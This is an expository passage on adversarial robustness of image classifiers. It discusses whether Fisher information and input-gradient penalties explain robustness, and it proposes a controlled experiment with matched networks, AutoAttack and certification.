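Networks trained to resist attacks also tend to have lower Fisher information. Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CW examples. Adversarial training lowered the average λ_max from 2.38 to 0.82 and the success rate of CW from 94% to 30%. In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2021), Terzi, Achille and colleagues reported that adversarial training lowered the Fisher information that a network's internal representations contain about the input.

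Lowering Fisher information does not necessarily produce robustness. Adversarial training may make the network less steep over the whole region it trains on, which protects against finite perturbations and also lowers the gradients at the data. A Fisher penalty acts only on the gradients at the data, and it can lower them in other ways, such as by raising confidence, adding noise or placing a steep slope between the classes.

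The Fisher information of an internal representation depends on the scale of its values. Suppose adversarial training halves every value in a deterministic layer and the next layer doubles its weights to compensate. The network's outputs stay the same, but the layer's Fisher information falls by a factor of four if a researcher adds noise of the same variance to the layer before and after the change.

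In the ResNet18 comparison, λ_max fell by about two-thirds with adversarial training, but PGD at 8/255 still fooled the adversarially trained network on 87% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with about 99% for the ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because training had used a different attack. But a robust network has to resist any perturbation within the budget, whichever attack finds it. By that standard, the large improvement against CW mostly reflects the choice of attack, yet λ_max fell almost as much as the CW success rate did.

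### Penalties on input gradients

Penalties on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input resemble Fisher penalties, but they use the label in the data, whereas Φ(x) averages over all labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Loss-gradient penalties therefore concentrate on inputs the network gets wrong, including confident mistakes where Φ(x) is low.

The best result for this approach comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), by Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba. They penalised the length of the loss gradient on unperturbed ImageNet images and reached 52% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adversarial training with three steps of PGD reached 56%, but the gradient penalty needed about 60% as much computation.

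This is considerable evidence in favour of a local criterion. A penalty computed only at the training images came close to matching a method that searches the whole allowed region at every step. A network trained with a local penalty can therefore be robust at a realistic perturbation budget, which the Taylor expansion alone gives no reason to expect.

But the penalty worked well only with smooth activation functions, and much less well with ReLU. This fits the role of the remainder in the expansion, since a smooth activation has no kinks where the slope can change suddenly. The penalty's success therefore seems to depend also on gradients changing slowly between the image and the edge of the perturbation budget. The result is for the loss gradient, and only a direct test would show whether penalising Φ(x) or λ_max works as well.

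### An experiment to separate the criteria

Existing experiments can't be used to choose between the three criteria because they change too many things at once. A better experiment would compare networks with the same architecture, training data and clean accuracy but different training methods, including ordinary training, penalties on Φ(x) and on λ_max, and adversarial training at several budgets. Comparing smooth and ReLU versions of each network would show how much the activation function matters.

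The next step is to find pairs of networks with the same average Fisher information. Multiplying a network's logits by a positive constant changes its Fisher information but not its predicted classes, so an experimenter could match two very different networks just by rescaling their logits. The comparison therefore needs a rule for setting the scale. One reasonable rule is to rescale each network's logits until its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images.

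Researchers should then measure robust accuracy at many budgets, starting well below the usual ones. Matched networks should have the same robust accuracy at every budget if Fisher information determines robustness, but only at small budgets if it is just a local measure. Researchers could use the budget at which the accuracies separate to judge how far they can rely on Fisher information. To choose between Φ(x) and λ_max, they could compare networks with equal traces but different largest eigenvalues. With ten classes, those eigenvalues can differ by up to a factor of nine.

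The attacks would have to include AutoAttack and attacks adapted to each penalty, with losses based on logits, many random starts and enough noise draws for a stable result. To detect a difference of two percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%, each network would have to be tested on about 5,000 images, which makes the difference twice its standard error. Several training runs per method would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

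Certificates would supply the lower bounds. Randomized smoothing changes the network's predictions, so the experimenter would have to run the attacks, compute the certificates and measure the Fisher information on the same smoothed classifier. Small networks allow a more direct test. The multilayer MNIST network of Pensia and colleagues has only 120 ReLU units, so exact verification is often feasible if the experimenter replaces the network's random feature with its mean. For each image, a verifier could either prove that no perturbation within the allowed size changes the prediction or find one that does, which would remove any doubt about gradient masking.
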